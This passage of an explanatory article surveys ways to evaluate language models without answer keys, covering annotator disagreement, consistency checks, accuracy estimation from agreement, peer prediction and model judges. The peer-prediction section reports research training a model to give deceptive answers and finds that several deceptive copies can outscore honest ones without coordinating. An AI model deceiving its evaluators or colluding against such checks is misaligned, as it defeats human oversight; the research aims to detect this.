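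A majority vote is the simplest way to get a reference answer, and it works well if the minority labels are independent mistakes. Some uses also need a single decision. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives the example of a court, which rules by majority but records the dissenting opinions. But a small panel may miss the majority view. If 60% of a population prefers one of two answers, a random panel of five will choose the other about 32% of the time. A vote also hides legitimate differences. In two datasets of people's preferences between model answers, more than 30% of the items contain disagreement, and an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists other causes, such as the format of an answer, personal taste and whether the model should have refused.

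Another option is to score a model against the whole distribution of labels. The grader compares the probability the model gives each answer with the share of annotators who chose it. One measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences. If annotators split six to four on an item, a model that outputs 60% and 40% has a distance of 0. A model that puts 100% on the majority answer has a distance of |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8, although scoring by majority vote would count both models as right. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict disagreement that used this measure. On a test of irony in nine languages, the best system's average distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution.

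This method rewards a model for recognising that people disagree, but it needs many labels for each item. The standard error of a 60% share is about 15 percentage points with ten annotators and 5 with a hundred. It also makes annotators' mistakes part of the target. If 30% of annotators misread a sentence, a model gets the best score by giving their answer a probability of 30%. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that such measures test whether a model matches people's opinions rather than whether it makes good decisions. A medical model could predict exactly how physicians would split on a question and still give patients bad advice.

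*Reporting results by group* shows whose judgements a model matches. A model that matches 60% of all labels might match 80% from one group and 40% from another of equal size. Xu and Jurgens review evidence that political and racial attitudes affect judgements of toxic language. On less socially charged tasks, demographic differences often explain little of the disagreement. Members of a group also disagree with one another, and collecting personal data creates privacy risks. In the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran, the winning team gained a lot from examples of each annotator's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographics, though another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. For the three psychiatrists, reporting results by the standard each applied would make more sense.

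If dataset builders correct obvious slips, reword ambiguous items and publish each annotator's labels, other researchers can calculate all three kinds of score, so the builders don't have to choose one method for everyone.

### Questions of value and advice

Some questions may have no true answer for annotators to find. Whether cleaner rivers are worth $500 a year to a household depends partly on what its members care about. Economists study such values with *stated-preference* surveys, which ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost. There is no market price to check the answers against, so economists developed other tests of whether they are credible. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) adapts these tests to language models.

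| Concept | Question about a language model | What Alexander and Kling did |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task ask what it is meant to ask, or could the model be recalling a published answer? | Used a published survey but withheld the name of its scale |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change when they should, and in the right direction? | Varied the price, the size of the benefit and household income |
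| Convergent validity | Do different ways of asking give the same result? | Compared question formats, and models with people |
| Criterion validity | Does the model act as its answers suggest? | Not tested |
| Reliability | Does the answer stay the same on repetition? | Asked each question ten times |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward telling users what they want to hear? | Not tested |
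| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently if it believes the stakes are real? | Not tested |

Alexander and Kling gave six models a survey about water quality in US river basins. Each model advised a four-person household to vote yes or no on policies that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in taxes for five years. The value of a policy was the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the model's votes were yes. They made the model an adviser because an adviser who recommends paying less for one policy than for another that achieves strictly less has made a mistake, whatever the household's values.

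Two older models failed the most basic test, that support should fall as the price rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the policy covered a river area away from home, but hardly at all when it covered the local one. In five of eight comparisons, they also valued an improvement to the whole region less than the same improvement to only the local area inside it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. No model's valuation fell as income rose, though the $3,000 limit made many comparisons easy to pass.

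A household could value clean water at more than $3,000, so a yes vote at that amount is not a contradiction in itself, but Haiku's other answers make its votes hard to defend. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax for a household earning $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The researchers did not swap the order of "yes" and "no" in the voting question, so a bias towards "yes" may explain some of the flat results.

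The two newest models did less well when compared with people. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the human answers are uncertain too.

As Alexander and Kling acknowledge, coherent answers are not necessarily correct. A model could pass the theoretical tests by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, or it could have learned from economics papers which answers pass. Coherent models can also disagree. For the same improvement to a non-local river area, Sonnet 5's estimated valuation was $462 a year and Terra's was $925, and the tests give no reason to prefer either.

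## Can errors be found, and accuracy estimated, without an answer key?

Checking for contradictions, as Alexander and Kling did with advice about clean water, can also expose mistakes on questions that have a true answer nobody knows yet, such as who will win an election. Estimating how often a model is wrong is harder. With several models, their error rates can sometimes be estimated without an answer key, but the usual method works only if the models' mistakes are unrelated, which they seldom are.

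### Consistency checks

A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method in which the tester looks for a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever the questions satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. If the questions satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. A tester who knows this rule can therefore detect an error without knowing any of the true answers.

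*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election example. A forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Here it is ten points higher, so at least one of the forecasts must be off by five points or more, though the check doesn't show which one.

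In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried such checks on three tasks where people cannot easily judge a single answer. One was chess, which programs play far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board does not affect either side's chances, so a program should rate both versions equally. Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After Black made that move, its estimate fell to zero. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

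Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two answers should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 52.6%. In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail based on defendants' criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a version the researchers had made worse.

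Reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reduce the others. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its failures on opposites to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions, which should get the same answer as the original, rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Newer models still fail these checks. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from the ForecastBench forecasting benchmark. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but their figures imply that the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

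Researchers compare different kinds of inconsistency on one scale by calculating how much a gambler betting at the model's odds could be sure of winning. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is a *Dutch book*, and one exists only if the probabilities contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the largest guaranteed profit against 15 models forecasting daily stock returns. In one example, a model gave these probabilities for the next day's return, measured in standard deviations.

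| Return | Probability | Gambler's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 40.00% | Buy a third of a unit |
| Between 0 and 1 | 38.33% | Buy a third of a unit |
| Between −1 and 1 | 81.67% | Sell a third of a unit |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they come to only 78.33%. The gambler therefore makes about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked, whatever the stock does. The profit also sets a minimum on the model's error, because at least one of the three probabilities must be wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points.

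Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Extra information sometimes made the contradictions worse, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B when Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a news headline to the question.

### Does a more consistent model get more answers right?

Models that give more consistent forecasts are often more accurate too. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by consistency and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

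The link between consistency and accuracy depends heavily on the check. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks on a range of older models. On one set of questions, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, where higher scores mean less accurate forecasts. On another set, violations of a rule about opposites had a correlation of −0.36, so the models with more violations were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Some of the positive correlations probably arise because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that consistency can stand in for accuracy in a model trained to be consistent.

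Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the team had targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

The election example helps explain why. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction changes both forecasts to 45%. The table shows the Brier score for the two questions together.

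| Result | Score for 40% and 50% | Score for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.3050 | 0.3025 |
| Candidate wins by 1% to 5% | 0.3050 | 0.2525 |
| Any other result | 0.2050 | 0.2025 |

The adjustment improves the combined score whatever happens, but only slightly in two of the three cases. It can also make an individual forecast worse, so someone who cares about only one of the questions has no guarantee of a better answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

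Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts. A language model with no special training for the task removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Making the smallest adjustment that removed every contradiction improved the score by 2.8%. The best method was a model trained to read GPT-5.1's reasoning for each forecast before changing it. It improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without the reasoning, the gain in accuracy fell to 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from the evidence behind the forecasts. The training also used the outcomes of earlier questions, so this method needed an answer key for those questions, though not for the ones it was correcting.

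A set of answers can be consistent and still all be wrong. If a model swapped "larger" and "smaller" every time it compared two different numbers, its answers would never contradict each other, but every one would be false. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Consistency checks can prove that a model has made mistakes, but a model that passes them could still have made any number of mistakes.

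### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several models answer the same questions, how often they agree gives some information about how accurate they are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating accuracy from agreement. Dawid and Skene developed it for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer.

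The method starts with provisional answers, such as those most observers gave. It uses them to estimate each observer's error rates, then re-estimates the probable answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The simplest case needs only algebra. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. Each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Models 1 and 2 agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Let *c*₁₂ be twice this rate minus one. It simplifies to

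*c*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels everything about models 2 and 3, which leaves

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃.

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then 2*a*₁ − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses only the agreement rates, gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3.

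The square root could also be −0.8. Models with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three, so we have to assume that the models do better than a coin flip, which is usually reasonable. Independence is a much stronger assumption, and the estimates can be badly wrong without it.

The next table shows the formula's results for three models that are each 80% accurate. The *correlation* between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

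| How the errors are related | Estimate for models 1 and 2 | Estimate for model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between 1 and 2 only | 87% | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between every pair | 87% | 87% |
| Models 1 and 2 are copies, 3 is independent | 100% | 68% |

The formula counts agreement between the copies as evidence that both are right, and lowers the independent model's estimated accuracy when it disagrees with them. When every pair of models has the same correlation, the agreement rates show no sign of a problem. Adding a fourth model related to the others in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the formula would also give that model 87%.

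*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models' errors may depend on one another in any way, because the models share training text, benchmarks and training methods. Without independence, the data can give only a range for the quantity being estimated. If two models disagree on 26% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 13%. They could also both be wrong on every question where they agree, which would raise the average to 87%. Checking a few answers by hand can narrow this range considerably.

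Ranking models may require less information than measuring their accuracy. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) take models in groups of three and have each one evaluate the other two to identify the worst. Repeating this over many groups reliably recovered the true rankings in tests on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue. But the method works only under certain conditions, and two models with the same faults could favour each other over a better third model.

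### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

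Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures probably overstate how often models share real mistakes. If two models give the same correct answer to a question with a faulty key, the count includes it as a shared error, and accurate models will do this most often. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would match more often than random guesses. Dawid and Skene's method still fails when errors coincide, whatever the cause.

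Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what shared errors mean for people who use one model to check another. If both models accept a false claim, there is no disagreement to alert anyone. Gorbett and colleagues call this *false agreement*. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

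false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
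| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

The maximum is 5% because two models can't share more errors than the better one makes. Both models are equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row the second model is useless as a check on the first.

### A lower bound from opposite claims

The formula requires the error rates, which normally come from an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues therefore combined agreement with a consistency check. They showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The researchers call the share of pairs on which this happens the *consistency floor*, and it is a lower bound on false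 agreement.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are consistent, so the check misses the shared error.

No analysis of these answers alone could close the gap. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers look the same whether "larger" is true or false. Without further assumptions, the only upper bound is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which was typically above 55% on every dataset, far too high to be useful. The lower bound also depends on the claims in each pair being genuine opposites. If both claims were true, two correct models would appear to share an error.

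Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They got each model's verdict in two ways, by asking it whether a claim was true and by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers the model computes while reading it. They needed labelled claims to train the probes but not to calculate the floor.

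For the models' own answers, the floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. The share was this high partly because many models said yes too readily and so often contradicted themselves. When the researchers raised the threshold for a yes until the models accepted as many claims as the probes did, the share fell to 30–78%. Probes trained on both claims in each pair seldom contradicted themselves. On BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages, the floor accounted for only 5% of the false agreement between probes of one type. In 73% of the cases, both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A low floor may therefore mean that two models share few errors, or that they share many but seldom contradict themselves.

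The same data provided a realistic test of Dawid and Skene's method. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate each model's error rate, and took the lower rate in each pair as a ceiling on false agreement. On claims about whether film reviews were positive or negative, false agreement exceeded this ceiling in 51 of 78 pairs. Results were better on other datasets, but without the labels nobody could have known where to trust the estimates.

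Developers sometimes choose a checking model from a different family, hoping it will make different mistakes. For one type of probe, the average error correlation was lower between families than within them (0.26 compared with 0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). For the other type, false agreement was slightly higher between families (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

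This is partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest comes from the *p*₁*p*₂ term, which shrinks only if the models become more accurate. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the difference for the second type of probe but didn't increase the benefit for the first. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair's shared errors on a labelled sample is a better guide than knowing who made the models.

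Confidence can help people decide which agreed answers to check. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Among the 10% with the narrowest margins, about 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. By checking these claims, reviewers would find more than twice as many shared errors for the same effort, but they would still miss any that both probes accepted with confidence.

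### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* is a way to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. The score depends on how much one model's answer helps to predict another's, not on whether the two agree.

1. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question.
2. One participant becomes the *source* and another the *target*.
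3. A separate model, the *expert*, calculates how probable the target's answer is before it sees the source's answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and calculates the probability again.
5. The source receives the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
6. The process repeats for every source, target and expert, and each participant's score is its average as a source.

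If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 40%, the source gains log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 10%, the source loses the same amount. The expert needn't be able to solve the problem. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict even other people's mistakes, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

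A theorem from earlier work on peer prediction supports the method under strict assumptions. Each participant must have a private answer, and all participants and experts must share the same beliefs about how likely every combination of private answers is. Under these conditions, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Other stable patterns of behaviour may exist, but none gives anyone a higher expected score than universal honesty.

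"Honest" here means that a participant reports its private answer, which may be false. If all the participants have learned the same mistake, the theorem implies that each has an incentive to give the same wrong answer.

Different models are unlikely to have identical beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues proved a second theorem that allows them to differ. It requires many participants and experts whose beliefs are drawn independently from one population and vary only within a limit. With high probability, a participant can then gain only a small amount by lying while the others are honest. A handful of models trained on similar text probably don't count as independent draws.

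Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

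Small experts were also better at telling honest participants from ones instructed to deceive. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source makes its predictions worse and gets a lower score.

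Peer prediction was much less successful at identifying correct answers. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so with the larger expert correct answers tended to score slightly lower. A 7-billion-parameter judge achieved 0.24. Such correlations are usually low when one of the two measures has only two values, here right and wrong. Averaged by subject, the scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone without an answer key would need other evidence to know in which subjects to trust peer prediction.

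The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, but several deceptive participants can defeat the method. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of the same Llama model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed with three deceptive copies. Peer prediction also did well in a test with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families.

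Qiu and colleagues leave a guarantee against collusion to future research. Such a guarantee would have to cover more than deliberate coordination, because the deceptive copies of Llama gained their advantage just by following similar instructions. Models that learned to deceive in the same way during training could gain the same advantage without communicating.

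## How far can one model be trusted to grade another?

Developers who need to grade thousands of free-text answers often use another model to judge whether each one is correct. The best judges are almost perfect when they have a reliable answer key, but they make many mistakes without one. A sample of human labels can correct the average score a judge assigns, but not its individual verdicts. Even then, the judge often saves less human work than developers might hope.

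### Comparing answers and solving problems

Suppose a question asks for the median efficiency of some type of solar cell, the answer key gives 15.2%, and a model answers "about 15%". A judge with the key only has to decide whether 15% is close enough to 15.2%. Without the key, the judge has to work out the median itself or guess from how plausible 15% sounds.

Comparing an answer with a key is usually much easier than checking it directly. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), even fairly small models that compared answers with a key agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other. But if a question asks for any network with a certain property, checking the property may be simpler than working out whether the answer and the key are the same network drawn differently.

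Many questions have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped establish the use of models as judges, tested them mostly on open-ended questions. The judge either picked the better of two answers or scored a single answer. Scores for single answers can be hard to interpret. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated responses from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. They nearly always gave preferred responses high scores, often above 8, but they scored rejected ones only slightly lower. When each rating was repeated ten times, even the most stable judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

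### What a judge loses without the key

Han and colleagues measured how much an answer key helps a judge, using their solar-cell questions, which have computed answers. Six systems each answered all 755 questions, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. All six used the same language model, Qwen3-14B, but with different sources of information. One had none, four searched published papers in different ways, and the sixth searched papers and queried the database of records.

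Three judges graded every answer under three conditions: with the answer key, with up to eight passages the system had retrieved (plus any database queries and their results), and with only the question and answer.

| Judge | Extra information | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy reported (true value 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
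| | Passages | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | None | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Passages | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | None | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Passages | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | None | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

The passages hardly helped Opus, because eight passages aren't enough to confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. They were also unreliable for questions about a single paper, where Opus still accepted 30% of wrong answers. A paper may report several devices, and a passage may not show which one the question is about.

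With passages, Opus's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers. The total was close because Opus happened to accept about as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones. Repeating the grading wouldn't have exposed these mistakes. Without the answer key, Opus gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time on a second run, although about 15% of its verdicts were wrong.

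Opus was least reliable when grading the system that queried the database. Without the key, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%; the true figure was 52.6%. When Opus could see the queries and results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. It could then spot some faulty queries, such as ones that confused lead-free tin cells with cells containing both tin and lead.

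With the answer key, Opus ranked all six systems correctly. Without it, both Qwen judges ranked the system with no sources first, although it was the least accurate of the six, at 4.2%. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of this system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had written the answers, and Qwen3-8B is a smaller model from the same family, so shared errors may explain part of the result.

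In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a weak judge can rank better models in exactly the wrong order on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and marks a model right when their answers agree. If every model gets right all the questions that the judge gets right, a model disagrees with the judge only when the judge is wrong and the model is right, so the more of these questions a model gets right, the lower its score.

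The computed key also had a few problems. Han and colleagues found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 answers depended on these records, but leaving them out changed each kappa by at most 0.005.

### When the key contradicts what the judge has learned

A judge given the answer key may still not use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the key they were given. For example, the correct answer to one question was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, and the new key was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge following the instructions should accept Joyce John II and reject Buffon.

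When researchers randomly swapped the answer keys to science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading against the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges most often erred by rejecting answers that matched the new key. When the researchers instead used a judge's own wrong answer as the key, its accuracy hardly changed. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but often didn't when the key conflicted with what they had learned in training.

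Newer models do much better. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

If a judge model sometimes ignores the answer key, its scores mix two standards, the key and the judge's own answers, and favour models whose answers match the judge's. This can still help when the key is wrong, but it is safer to have the judge grade strictly against the key and list its disagreements separately, so that a person can check whether the key needs correcting.

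### Would a different kind of judge make different mistakes?

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five judges on 5,003 decisions about whether, or how well, a piece of writing met a criterion. Three were ordinary language models that can reason before giving a verdict. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were *decision models*, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but were often no more accurate.

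The researchers compared Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded scales with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

These shared errors limit the value of a second opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the remaining cases to a language model. At best, it was 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Combining several judges' verdicts brought no reliable gain over the best judge alone.

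Some of the shared errors may have been mistakes in the human labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. When several judges contradict a label, the label is worth checking as well as the judges.

### Correcting a judge's known error rates

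Researchers often defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with people, but a judge can agree with people on most answers and still give a misleading score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the raters accepted 72.0%, because nearly all the disagreements were over answers that only the raters accepted. As Dorner and colleagues point out, with 88.3% agreement a judge's score can be wrong by up to 11.7 points in either direction.

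A human-labelled sample gives the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). If a model's true accuracy is θ, the share of its answers that the judge accepts is

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong ones. Solving for θ gives

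θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, and is known to accept 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and reject 60% of wrong ones (its specificity). The model's true accuracy is then (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or about 73%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, it reduces to the earlier correction for a yes-or-no test with faulty answer keys.

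The denominator, 0.55, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. The difference between two models' pass rates is J times the difference in their true accuracy, so a 10-point difference in accuracy becomes 5.5 points with this judge. Its pass rate overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below about 89% and understates it for any model above that.

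Dividing by J magnifies random error too. If the two error rates are estimated from 200 randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error on the 73% is about 8 points. Using only the 200 human labels would give a margin of about 6 points. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

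### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the judge's average error directly:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled answers.

Each label is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 200 of them.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
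|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 135 | 21 | 156 |
| **Judge rejects** | 7 | 37 | 44 |
| **Total** | 142 | 58 | 200 |

In this sample, people accepted 71% and the judge accepted 78%, so the average difference is −7 points. The estimate is 80% − 7 points = 73%.

The human labels alone would give 71%. The judge accepted 78% of this sample but 80% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample has a slightly lower share of correct answers than the full set. The method therefore adds two points, giving 73%. This correction reduces the standard error from about 3.2 points to 2.6, as much as labelling roughly 100 more answers would.

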